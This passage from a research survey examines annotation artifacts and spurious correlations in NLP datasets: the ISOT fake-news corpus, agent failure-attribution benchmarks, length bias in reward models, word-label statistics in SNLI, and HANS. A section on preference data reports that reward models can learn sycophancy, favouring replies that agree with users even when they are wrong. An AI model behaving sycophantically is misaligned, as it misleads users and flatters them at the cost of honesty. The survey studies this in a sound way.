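| Only those with the dominant wording | T5-large | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | T5-base | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| All | T5-large | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The larger model had a smaller gap under both kinds of training. With DROP included, Parmar and colleagues found a gap of 24.5% for the base models after narrow training and 7.1% after full training, compared with 8.3% and 2.6% for the large models. Size helped less with BART, another model. After full training, both sizes of BART scored roughly 10% lower on items without the dominant wording.

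On DROP, a model trained only on questions with the dominant wording scored 75.7 on such questions and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so a difference in difficulty, which could also produce such gaps, does not explain this one. The model probably scored low because "how many" questions always ask for a number, so training only on them gave it no practice with questions that ask for a name or a phrase.

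### Choosing the sources

Builders can create a pattern even when nobody writes new text for the dataset. ISOT, a popular corpus for detecting fake news, contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Labeling articles by publisher takes much less work than checking each one, but it also means that the publisher perfectly predicts the label. The designers of the story cloze task, by contrast, had made sure that the writer's identity gave no information about the label.

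Classifiers routinely score above 98% on this corpus. Verma (2026) audited it in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* and found three easy ways to get such a score. Every article has a subject field, and the real articles use two subject names that never appear among the fake ones. A classifier that saw only this field made no mistakes. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also contains thousands of duplicates, so after an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles appear word for word in the training set.

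Verma removed all three, and the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. The classifier was now using differences in house style. Reuters articles contain "said", the names of weekdays and the heading "factbox", while the fake ones contain "video", "featured image" and credits to the photo agency Getty. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926. So many words distinguish the two groups that removing the obvious ones can't make the corpus a test of truthfulness.

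More training on the same corpus wouldn't solve the problem either. Every Reuters article in it is labelled real and every article from the flagged outlets is labelled fake, so a model that recognises Reuters would score as well as one that recognises truth, just as position worked as well as shape for the stars and moons.

To find out which rule the classifiers had learned, Verma tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. When shown one false and one true statement, the classifiers gave the false one the higher "fake" score only 54% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. All of them were less accurate than labelling every statement "real". The change of format may explain some of this failure, because the statements average 18 words and the articles 415.

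Verma avoided that problem with a test within ISOT, training classifiers on articles about some subjects and testing them on articles about others. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had an F1 of 0.999 on the random split but only 0.259 on the new subjects, where it labelled nearly everything fake. Fake articles were also much rarer in this test, which lowers F1. After Verma corrected for this, DistilBERT scored 0.689, while the best word-based classifier scored 0.943. Splitting the articles by date instead made very little difference, presumably because publishers' house styles hardly changed. A developer who tested only on later articles would therefore have concluded that the classifiers were reliable.

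### Deciding which step is to blame

Some tasks have no clear answer for many examples, so the builders have to adopt a convention. This happens in research on AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a database. When an agent fails, its developers want to know which step went wrong. Benchmarks for this problem label one step in each failed run and score a second model, called a judge, on whether it identifies that step.

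Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, so the researchers could replay a failed run and test, after each change the agent made to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce that state. The decisive step was the first change that made this impossible.

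Most failed runs had no decisive step. The agents had done no damage but had stopped too early, often by transferring the customer to a human. In one collection of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66. For the rest, Naagarajan and Streif used the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run. This convention is sensible, but it makes the label predictable without reading the run. Always choosing the last step was correct for 67% of failures by a large agent serving airline customers, 88% by a smaller one, and 96% when the smaller agent served retail customers.

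The rule's success came from the convention. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best position-based rule scored 44.2%. Random guessing would have scored 42.5% because the runs were so short. Naagarajan and Streif point out that their own labelling method partly guarantees the high scores, and that position is much less predictive on several other benchmarks. On one benchmark of faulty mathematical solutions, it does little better than chance.

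The convention also made judges look worse at reading the runs than they were. GPT-4o scored below the last-step rule, mainly because it looked for an early root cause. The researchers then told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that giving up counts as the decisive step when the agent has done no damage. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller airline agent and from 5% to 31% on the large one. The runs were the same, so much of the original error came from defining "decisive" differently from the builders.

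In other benchmarks, the builders know which step is faulty because they caused the fault. For Who&When Pro, they added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it commit an error, then let the run continue. The label is correct, but the procedure can leave traces that reveal the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found an extreme case in 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game. The agent's written reasoning stopped after the error, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. By comparison, GPT-4.1 found the error 58.8% of the time when given the whole run.

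This trace was specific to ALFAgent. In most of the other agent systems in Who&When Pro, the position of the error was more informative. Always choosing the final step or always choosing the second-to-last, depending on which worked better for each system, gave the right answer on 51.4% of all 6,257 text-based runs, but on only two of ALFAgent's runs.

Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on ALFAgent's labels, and both found at least 99.7% of the errors. To test how the models did this, Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after each error with plausible text about the task and left the error unchanged. Accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 31 to 36 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Before training on the labels, the larger model lost 4.5 points from the same change. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and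 9 points. The trained models had learned to rely on the missing reasoning, a side effect of the builders' procedure. They usually didn't do so by naming the last step with reasoning, since few of their answers moved to the new last step once the text was filled in.

The wording of deliberately inserted errors may also differ from that of natural ones. Xu and Gao examined this with AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. A classifier that read only the words of the current step located 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% and 54.5%. Subject matter could explain some of this contrast, because all the failures in coding tasks were inserted. In a larger sample without coding tasks, a classifier that used the words of a step still scored 64.2% on inserted errors, compared with 44.6% for one that saw only features such as position and length.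 The words gave no advantage on natural errors.

### Labels that record a preference

Human preferences are a limiting case, because the annotator's judgement is exactly what the model is supposed to predict. Developers of chatbots show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In the usual setup, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores r determine the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

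P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a higher score for A makes A the more likely choice. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices, whatever their reasons. If raters tend to choose longer replies, a reward model that scores longer replies higher will predict their choices better.

In NLI, a label is meant to describe how two sentences relate, so the annotator's tastes should not affect it. A preference label records a rater's choice. If a reward model is meant to predict those choices, raters' preference for longer replies is not an artifact. Developers usually want the model to measure how good a reply is, though, and for that purpose the preference is an artifact.

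The two aims can conflict. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Bu and colleagues tested two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods made the models worse at predicting human preferences overall. On prompts where length mattered and raters favoured the longer reply, the failure rate more than doubled.

Recent measurements suggest that the preference for longer replies is real but often small. In the human preference data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen replies averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *PIKA* (2025) reports a somewhat stronger tendency in a reward model that scored five replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest reply scored highest 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length were irrelevant. A small preference in the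 data can still have large effects, because training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which this training greatly amplified a slight skew towards length.

A preference for longer answers is also hard to distinguish from a preference for better ones. *JudgmentBench* (2026) paired replies that were meant to differ in quality, and the better reply was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Human judges chose the better reply only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't just picking the longer text. But when they did choose the longer reply, the data can't show whether they preferred its length or its content. A follow-up made the weaker replies longer, but rewriting a reply to a new length can change its quality too.

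Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test of length bias, because a solution can be longer without being less correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how reward models score such solutions. An older model, based on the language model DeBERTa, gave wordier solutions higher scores, while some state-of-the-art models gave them lower scores. Developers' attempts to remove the raters' preference for longer answers may have introduced a preference for shorter ones.

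Raters' tastes also differ. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), three people judged each pair of replies, which differed in a feature such as length or flattery. Agreement on the length pairs was 71.9%, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds and a unanimous vote as one. All three raters therefore agreed on only about one in six of these pairs, even after the researchers had excluded ties and three-way splits. A reward model trained on such votes predicts the choices of a kind of average rater, whose tastes may not match any one person's.

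Reward models may also learn to prefer replies that agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes two reasons why raters might reward agreement. They may find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's opinion. Or they may share that opinion and choose the reply that matches it. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, so developers could reduce it by having someone else rate them. In both cases, the model can learn to favour agreement even if the data contain equal numbers of users on each side of every issue, because the raters favour whichever side the user is on.

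An influential earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. But the more recent *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which compares three preference datasets, finds that this preference depends on whether the user is right. Raters often favoured agreement when the user had made a valid factual claim, as good raters should. Agreement also often raised a reply's chances of being preferred in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, two widely used datasets, but often lowered them in the third, Community Alignment.

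These results count against the simple explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters like flattery. But raters could contribute to sycophancy even if they judged every reply well. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, most of the better replies will agree with the user. A reward model could then learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong, and that bias would come from whoever chose the prompts.

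## When a correlation counts as an artifact

Whether raters' preference for longer replies is an artifact depends on what the reward model is for. Correlations between single words and labels can also be hard to classify. "Sleeping" predicts contradiction in SNLI because of how people wrote the dataset, but a film review that contains "amazing" is probably favourable regardless of how the dataset was built.

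A dataset builder's habit can be hard to tell from a fact about language or the world, as with "not" in a contradiction, "animal" in place of "dog", or "amazing" in a film review.

### Three words

Adding "not" to a sentence usually reverses its meaning, so it is a legitimate way to contradict something, and an easy one for a worker in a hurry. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) found that 58.4% of the SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions and 20.0% were entailments. Only 3.3% of all contradictions contained one of these words, so the pattern affects few examples.

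The negation usually matters to the label in these contradictions. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) examined 100 SNLI pairs containing negation and judged whether removing it would change the label. They could ignore the negation in 93% of the neutral pairs but in only 24% of the contradictions. They also found that just 1.19% of SNLI's sentences contain negation. Captions mostly describe what is visible, so a person who wrote "not" probably had a reason to.

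People also use negation to contradict each other outside datasets. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and other existing texts. Negation accounted for 17.6% of them, and mismatched numbers, such as two different death tolls, for 29.0%. But this doesn't establish that "not" predicts contradiction in ordinary text, because "not" is also common in sentences that contradict nothing. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues found negation in 9% to 30% of sentences in seven collections of general English, so 17.6% is not obviously high. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, states that the correlation exists in crowdsourced data but not in more natural text. The figures are compatible with that claim but don't prove it, because the first study measured a share of contradictions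 and the second a share of all sentences.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that language models given nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers also put negation words in their contradictions. This suggests that the task itself encourages negation, although the models may also have learned the habit from human writing.

Every dog is an animal, so a premise about a dog can entail a hypothesis about an animal. But this gives no reason to expect entailment from the hypothesis alone. "The animal is asleep", for example, contradicts a premise about a running dog. The labels are correct given what "animal" means, but the word predicts entailment in SNLI because workers found general words more useful for writing true captions than for writing the other two kinds.

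Film reviewers wrote "amazing" because they liked the film, not to fill a quota of positive examples, so the word correlated with positive reviews before any dataset builder collected them. The correlation still isn't fully reliable, since a reviewer can also write that a film was "not amazing" or that "it is amazing anyone paid to see it."

### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a definition under which all three words are artifacts. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. If there are two labels, then

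p(label | word) = 1/2

for every word, and with three labels it is 1/3. They argue that language understanding is a problem of this kind, because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. Every simple correlation between a word and a label is therefore spurious.

The argument is easiest to accept for NLI, where many researchers were already troubled that "cat" or "sleeping" could give away a label, and more surprising for film reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" occurs more often in favourable reviews, and that a company which only wants to sort reviews should use that correlation. But they regard it as a fact about how often reviewers choose the word. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a hostile review and reads the rest of the sentence, so a test of that competence should contain enough hostile uses of "amazing" that the word alone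 does not predict whether a review is favourable.

Researchers can apply this definition by counting, without guessing what a writer was thinking. It also allows a simple mathematical model of how a habit distorts a dataset.

### From a habit to a correlation

Suppose a task has two labels, positive and negative, and a writer considers possible examples in which some word occurs equally often with each. The writer is slightly reluctant to pair the word with the negative label, and so discards each such pairing with probability r and considers another example. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling.

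Of every 200 candidates that contain the word, 100 are positive, and the writer keeps them all. The other 100 are negative, and the writer keeps 100(1 − r) of them. The replacements go through the same filter, so they don't change the proportions. In the finished dataset,

p(positive | word) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the result is 0.5, so the word is uninformative. With r = 0.5 it is 0.67, and with r = 1 the word never appears with the negative label. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of the outcome and don't claim that people really write this way.

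A weak habit is hard to detect in a small dataset. If the writer discards one in ten of the disfavoured pairings (r = 0.1), the probability of a positive label rises only from 0.5 to 0.526. Among 100 occurrences of the word, that means about 53 positive examples instead of 50, which could easily happen by chance.

To work out how much chance variation to expect, treat each occurrence as the toss of a coin that gives "positive" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), so the share of positives in n independent tosses has variance

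p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

where the right-hand side comes from substituting p = 1/(2 − r). Gardner and colleagues print this formula with the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared, which appears to be a slip. For an unbiased word with 100 occurrences, their version would give a standard deviation of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.05. Their statistical test is unaffected, because it uses the standard formula:

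z = (observed share − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p₀ is the share for an uninformative word, and z is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and p₀. With two labels, the z to expect from a habit of strength r simplifies to √n × r/(2 − r), which gives these values:

| r | p(positive \| word) | z at 100 occurrences | z at 10,000 | z at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
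| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 3.3 | 33 | 333 |

Collecting more data by the same process therefore doesn't weaken the habit. The probability stays at 0.526 however many examples the writer produces, while the chance variation around it shrinks. A learner, like a statistician, can't reliably distinguish a slight habit from noise in 100 occurrences, but it can in 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues say that datasets deviate more from a competency problem as they grow. A test can detect more deviations in a larger dataset, but the deviations themselves are not larger. In a large enough dataset, almost any word will fail the test, including words whose effect is too small to matter. For example, a classifier that relied on the word in the table's top row would be right 50.3% of the time.

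Hiring more writers reduces a dataset's skew only if their habits differ. If one writer avoids using a word in negative examples and another avoids it equally in positive ones, the two skews cancel out. But if the instructions give every writer the same habit, a thousand writers will produce the same skew as one.

### Testing every word in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all of SNLI's roughly 28,000 distinct words, with p₀ = 1/3. Testing so many words at the usual significance level would produce many false positives, so they divided their 1% level by the number of words. A word then needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact.

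Far more words passed this threshold than a ranking by PMI would suggest. Unlike PMI, z accounts for word frequency without smoothing or a cutoff, so the rare word "opposing" scores only about 3, and very common words can pass with a slight skew. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral, perhaps because neutral hypotheses often add a purpose, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

In the human data, "there" leans towards entailment, though its probability is below the 0.8 minimum that Proebsting and Poliak set for a give-away word. The example in SNLI's instructions may therefore have influenced people too, which qualifies the earlier comparison with language models.

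Other ways of weighing frequency produce different lists. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) compares two versions of a measure that multiplies association by frequency. The standard version's top 15 for contradiction in SNLI included only one word pair with an explicit negation, "nobody is". Replacing frequency with its logarithm put more negations in the top 15, and every entry in the new list indicated contradiction with a probability above 0.85.

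The z-scores for words in SNLI are probably somewhat too high, because the test assumes occurrences are independent. The average worker wrote more than 200 hypotheses, so one worker's favourite phrase can count as many separate pieces of evidence. This hardly matters for "sleeping", whose z would be about 45 on Proebsting and Poliak's counts, but it could matter for words just above the threshold.

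Gardner and colleagues also measured whether models had learned these skews. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, excluding words that occurred fewer than 20 times. They gave each word to a trained model as the entire input, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round, and averaged the probability the model assigned to the label. For ALBERT, a small 2019 language model trained further on SNLI, the average probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the much smaller NLI dataset RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points, which fits the idea that a habit is easier to learn from more data. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word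 inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

Dataset builders can also run the test before they publish. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese dataset about inferences involving time, was generated from templates, and its builders changed the templates and vocabulary when a word correlated with a label. But the test covers only one feature at a time, as *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) points out. Feng and colleagues' code-word dataset, for example, would pass it.

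### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the definition puts very different correlations in one category. If "The pizza was amazing" comes from restaurant reviews whose writers mostly like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

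Eisenstein separates two properties that these examples combine. A word is informative if the label's probabilities change when the word is present. The label is counterfactually invariant to the word if replacing only that word in a sentence would not change the label. Researchers can measure informativeness by counting, but to judge invariance they need to know what determines the label.

"Pizza" is informative even though the label is invariant to it. Eisenstein considers such correlations the ones worth removing, because they tend not to hold in data from other sources. A word can also be uninformative even though the label depends on it. The table below shows four ways people express an opinion of a pizza. The percentages in the third column are invented but describe a natural way of talking, and those in the last column are what a competency problem requires.

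| Sentence | Sentiment | Plain speakers | Competency problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive | 45% | 25% |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive | 5% | 25% |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative | 45% | 25% |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative | 5% | 25% |

Among the plain speakers, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. In the last column only half are, so the word is uninformative there. Replacing it would still reverse the meaning of every sentence that contains it. For the split to be even, half of the satisfied customers have to write that the pizza wasn't disappointing. The plain speakers' reviews fail the test even though the speakers aren't biased in any ordinary sense.

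Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues were too quick to blame correlations on annotators' biases. A high z-statistic shows that a word and a label are associated in the data, but deciding whether the association is a problem requires knowledge of the task.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) bases two measures on the idea of replacing a word. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

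Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones, then trained a model on a version of the data in which the marks no longer predicted the label. Removing information about the marks, which have no bearing on entailment, from the model's internal representation did not noticeably affect its accuracy. Removing information about how many words the premise and hypothesis shared, which is often necessary for judging entailment, reduced accuracy substantially.

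However, the replacement test is too lenient to identify builders' habits. If the premise is about a man inspecting a uniform, "The man is sleeping" contradicts it and "The man is working" doesn't, so "sleeping" passes the test just as "not" does in other contradictions. "Animal" also passes, because most of the words that could replace it would break the entailment. Joshi and colleagues recognise that a word can affect the label and also be more common under that label because of the workers' inclinations. Detecting those inclinations requires counting words over many examples, because replacing a word in a single example can only show its effect on the label.

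### Words that ought to be informative

Another reply to Gardner and colleagues is that a good reader should use single-word correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that most text leaves much unsaid, so readers rely on what is usually true. They assume that a person is happy to receive a gift, or that an elephant is taller than a zebra, unless told otherwise. A reader who refused to assume such things without confirmation would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky call these assumptions fallback meanings, and use them to argue against balancing every correlation out of a dataset.

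The fallback of taking a word like "amazing" as praise seems to usually work in film reviews. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) found negation in 16% of the sentences in SST-2, a popular collection of film reviews, but 63% of the negations they sampled made no difference to the sentiment. If that share holds for the whole collection, negation decides the label in only about 6% of sentences, so a reader who takes "amazing" as praise will seldom be wrong because of negation.

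Falling back on a correlation when context is missing becomes dangerous if the model treats the result as certain. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The reviewer could have been delighted or disappointed, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating which words influenced the model all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential. One sentence can't establish how common this is, but it illustrates that a good reader can use a correlation as long as they also notice when the context is missing.

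Gardner and colleagues could accept most of this, since they allow that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews. The remaining disagreement is about what a test should reward. A model that knows the usual meanings of words will score well on a test containing only typical sentences, even if it can't handle exceptions. But if exceptions are as common as typical cases, the test penalises a sensible default.

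### What the builder meant to test

Researchers use "spurious" in several ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations. They found that 126 called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because using it could do harm, and 53 because a person would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 used the standard statistical definition, a correlation without a causal link.

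Calling a correlation an artifact because it fails on new data still requires deciding which new data matter, since no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. For example, a model can identify fake news well from house style as long as the articles come from the same publishers as its training data. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends less on the data than on what developers want from their model.

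Whether a pattern counts as an annotation artifact also depends partly on what the builder wants the dataset to do. The word "amazing" can be useful evidence for sorting reviews but a flaw in a test of understanding. Why the pattern exists is a separate, historical question. Parmar and colleagues' students wrote "What is the name" more often after seeing examples that contained it, and that would be true even if the builders were happy with the wording.

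For finding out what models learn from dataset builders, where a correlation came from matters more than whether anyone objects to it. A model that predicts entailment when it sees "animal" has learned an effect of the workers' habit. But when a sentiment model predicts praise from the word "amazing", it has learned how reviewers write, since the builder only collected the reviews.

"Not" falls between these cases, and we can't tell from existing counts how much of its 58.4% comes from the English language and how much from the workers' haste. A researcher could compare a dataset of film reviews with film reviews in general, but NLI has no such population, because premises and hypotheses form pairs only when someone chooses which sentences to put together.

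## Whether models that see the whole input use the artifacts

The word "animal" predicts entailment in SNLI, so a model could use it as a cue to label some examples. A particular trained model does use the cue if its answers depend on whether the word is present.

A good score from a partial-input baseline shows only that a cue is available. A hypothesis-only model has to rely on cues in the hypotheses because it sees nothing else. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a person learning a task from examples that lack essential information. The person has to learn superficial cues, but might learn the task properly if the examples were complete.

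Ordinary test scores can't show whether a full-input model relied on an artifact or compared the premise with the hypothesis. If the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis describes him sleeping, the word "sleeping" alone and a comparison of the sentences both lead to "contradiction". Deleting the premise at test time doesn't reliably separate the two either. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained on pairs has never seen half a pair, so its answer may just be a reaction to unfamiliar input. More informative experiments use complete examples in which the artifact points to the wrong answer.

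### Arguments with the cues balanced

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, built such examples for a task about everyday arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, called warrants. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

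The best of BERT's 20 runs scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. This surprised Niven and Kao because the items seem to require world knowledge that nobody had supplied. They found that "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that choosing that warrant in those items was right 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run reached 71%.

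The task's designers wrote the wrong warrants so that negating the claim would make them right. To find out what the full-input model was doing, Niven and Kao added to the test set a copy of each item with the claim negated and the answer swapped, so that every warrant was right once and wrong once. A model that ignores the claim must score exactly 50% on this test. BERT, still trained on the original kind of item, averaged 50.4%, and its best run scored 53.3%.

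Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their test does show that reversing the claim had almost no useful effect on BERT's choices. But the word "not" can't have been the whole explanation, because on the original test items the warrant with "not" was right only 52% of the time. BERT also had just 1,210 training items, and in five of the 20 runs it failed to learn even those. Also training it on negated claims raised its score above chance, though Niven and Kao attribute this to patterns linking words in the claim to words in the warrant.

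### Word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this rule because it doesn't see the premise. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Lack of data would be a poor explanation for such errors, since MultiNLI has nearly 393,000 training examples.

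The researchers also considered two narrower versions of the rule, and counted the training examples on each side:

| Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Example where this fails | Training examples that fit | Training examples that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
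| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the ones below it. A model may learn little even from the 261 exceptions, since 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, as in the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those with another simple rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that exceptions are rare because of how crowdworkers write. This fits the evidence that SNLI's workers often produced entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. A worker who needs a false sentence is presumably less likely to write one by rearranging the premise's words.

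They then generated a test set called HANS, with 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. In half of the examples the hypothesis follows from the premise. In the other half it doesn't, although a model using one of the rules would predict that it does. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, most of their scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every example like "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge".

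Nearly all the models' errors on HANS were predictions of entailment when the hypothesis didn't follow, and the general difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain this pattern. The sentences are odd, and 95 crowdworkers averaged only 76% accuracy on them, although three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%).

BERT could learn to tell who called whom. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data, about 8% of the original size, BERT did very well on HANS. But the added examples could also teach it new shortcuts. In one run, none of the passive premises in those examples entailed their hypotheses, and BERT then got every test example wrong in which a passive premise did.

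More extensive pretraining also helps. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that after training on MultiNLI, BERT scored about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, scored about 74%. But in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models trained on MultiNLI still answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples, which limits their accuracy to about 55%.

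### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a model trained on data full of artifacts can still override them. They picked SNLI test examples that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. Then they edited each premise by hand to change the correct label and left the hypothesis alone. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

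They made 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label and gave them to a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. Its accuracy on the edited examples was:

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

A model that answered from the hypothesis alone would have kept giving the old label and scored close to zero, so RoBERTa must have used the premise in most cases. Its accuracy was above 70% for five of the label changes but 42% for the change from neutral to entailment, although Srikanth and Rudinger summarise it as consistently above 70%. With 50 examples the margin of error is about 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

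Neutral hypotheses typically add details, and RoBERTa may have learned to treat those kinds of details as unsettled even when the new premise settles them. The cues for contradiction were apparently easier to override, since the model correctly labeled 90% of the examples changed from contradiction to entailment.

Accuracy averages 73% over the six cells, compared with 91% on the normal SNLI test set. Some of that drop probably comes from reliance on the hypothesis, but some may come from the edited pairs being less clear-cut. A second researcher, who labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, agreed with those answers substantially but not perfectly.

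Srikanth and Rudinger made another 300 edits for a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 75% and 76% on the two possible label changes. The bag-of-words model, which also saw the full input, scored only 16% on the SNLI edits and 24.3% on these 300. Low scores were partly inevitable, because the examples were selected partly on the basis of the model's correct answers before the edits, and those answers were now wrong. Still, the scores make it unlikely that the edits introduced obvious new words that give away the label.

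The two researchers conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is an "agnostic" warning sign, meaning that the full-input model might be ignoring the rest of the input and has to be checked.

### Swapping the premise

Editing premises by hand is slow. Elazar and colleagues automated the idea in their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, or CAT, which for NLI works as follows:

1. Run the trained model on the original pairs and keep those it labels entailment or contradiction.
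2. Keep each hypothesis, but replace its premise with the premise of another example chosen at random.
3. Run the model on the new pair. The sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so the right answer is neutral.
4. Do this with five different premises per hypothesis and count how often the prediction changes.

The score is

attentiveness = changed predictions / (5 × number of pairs kept)

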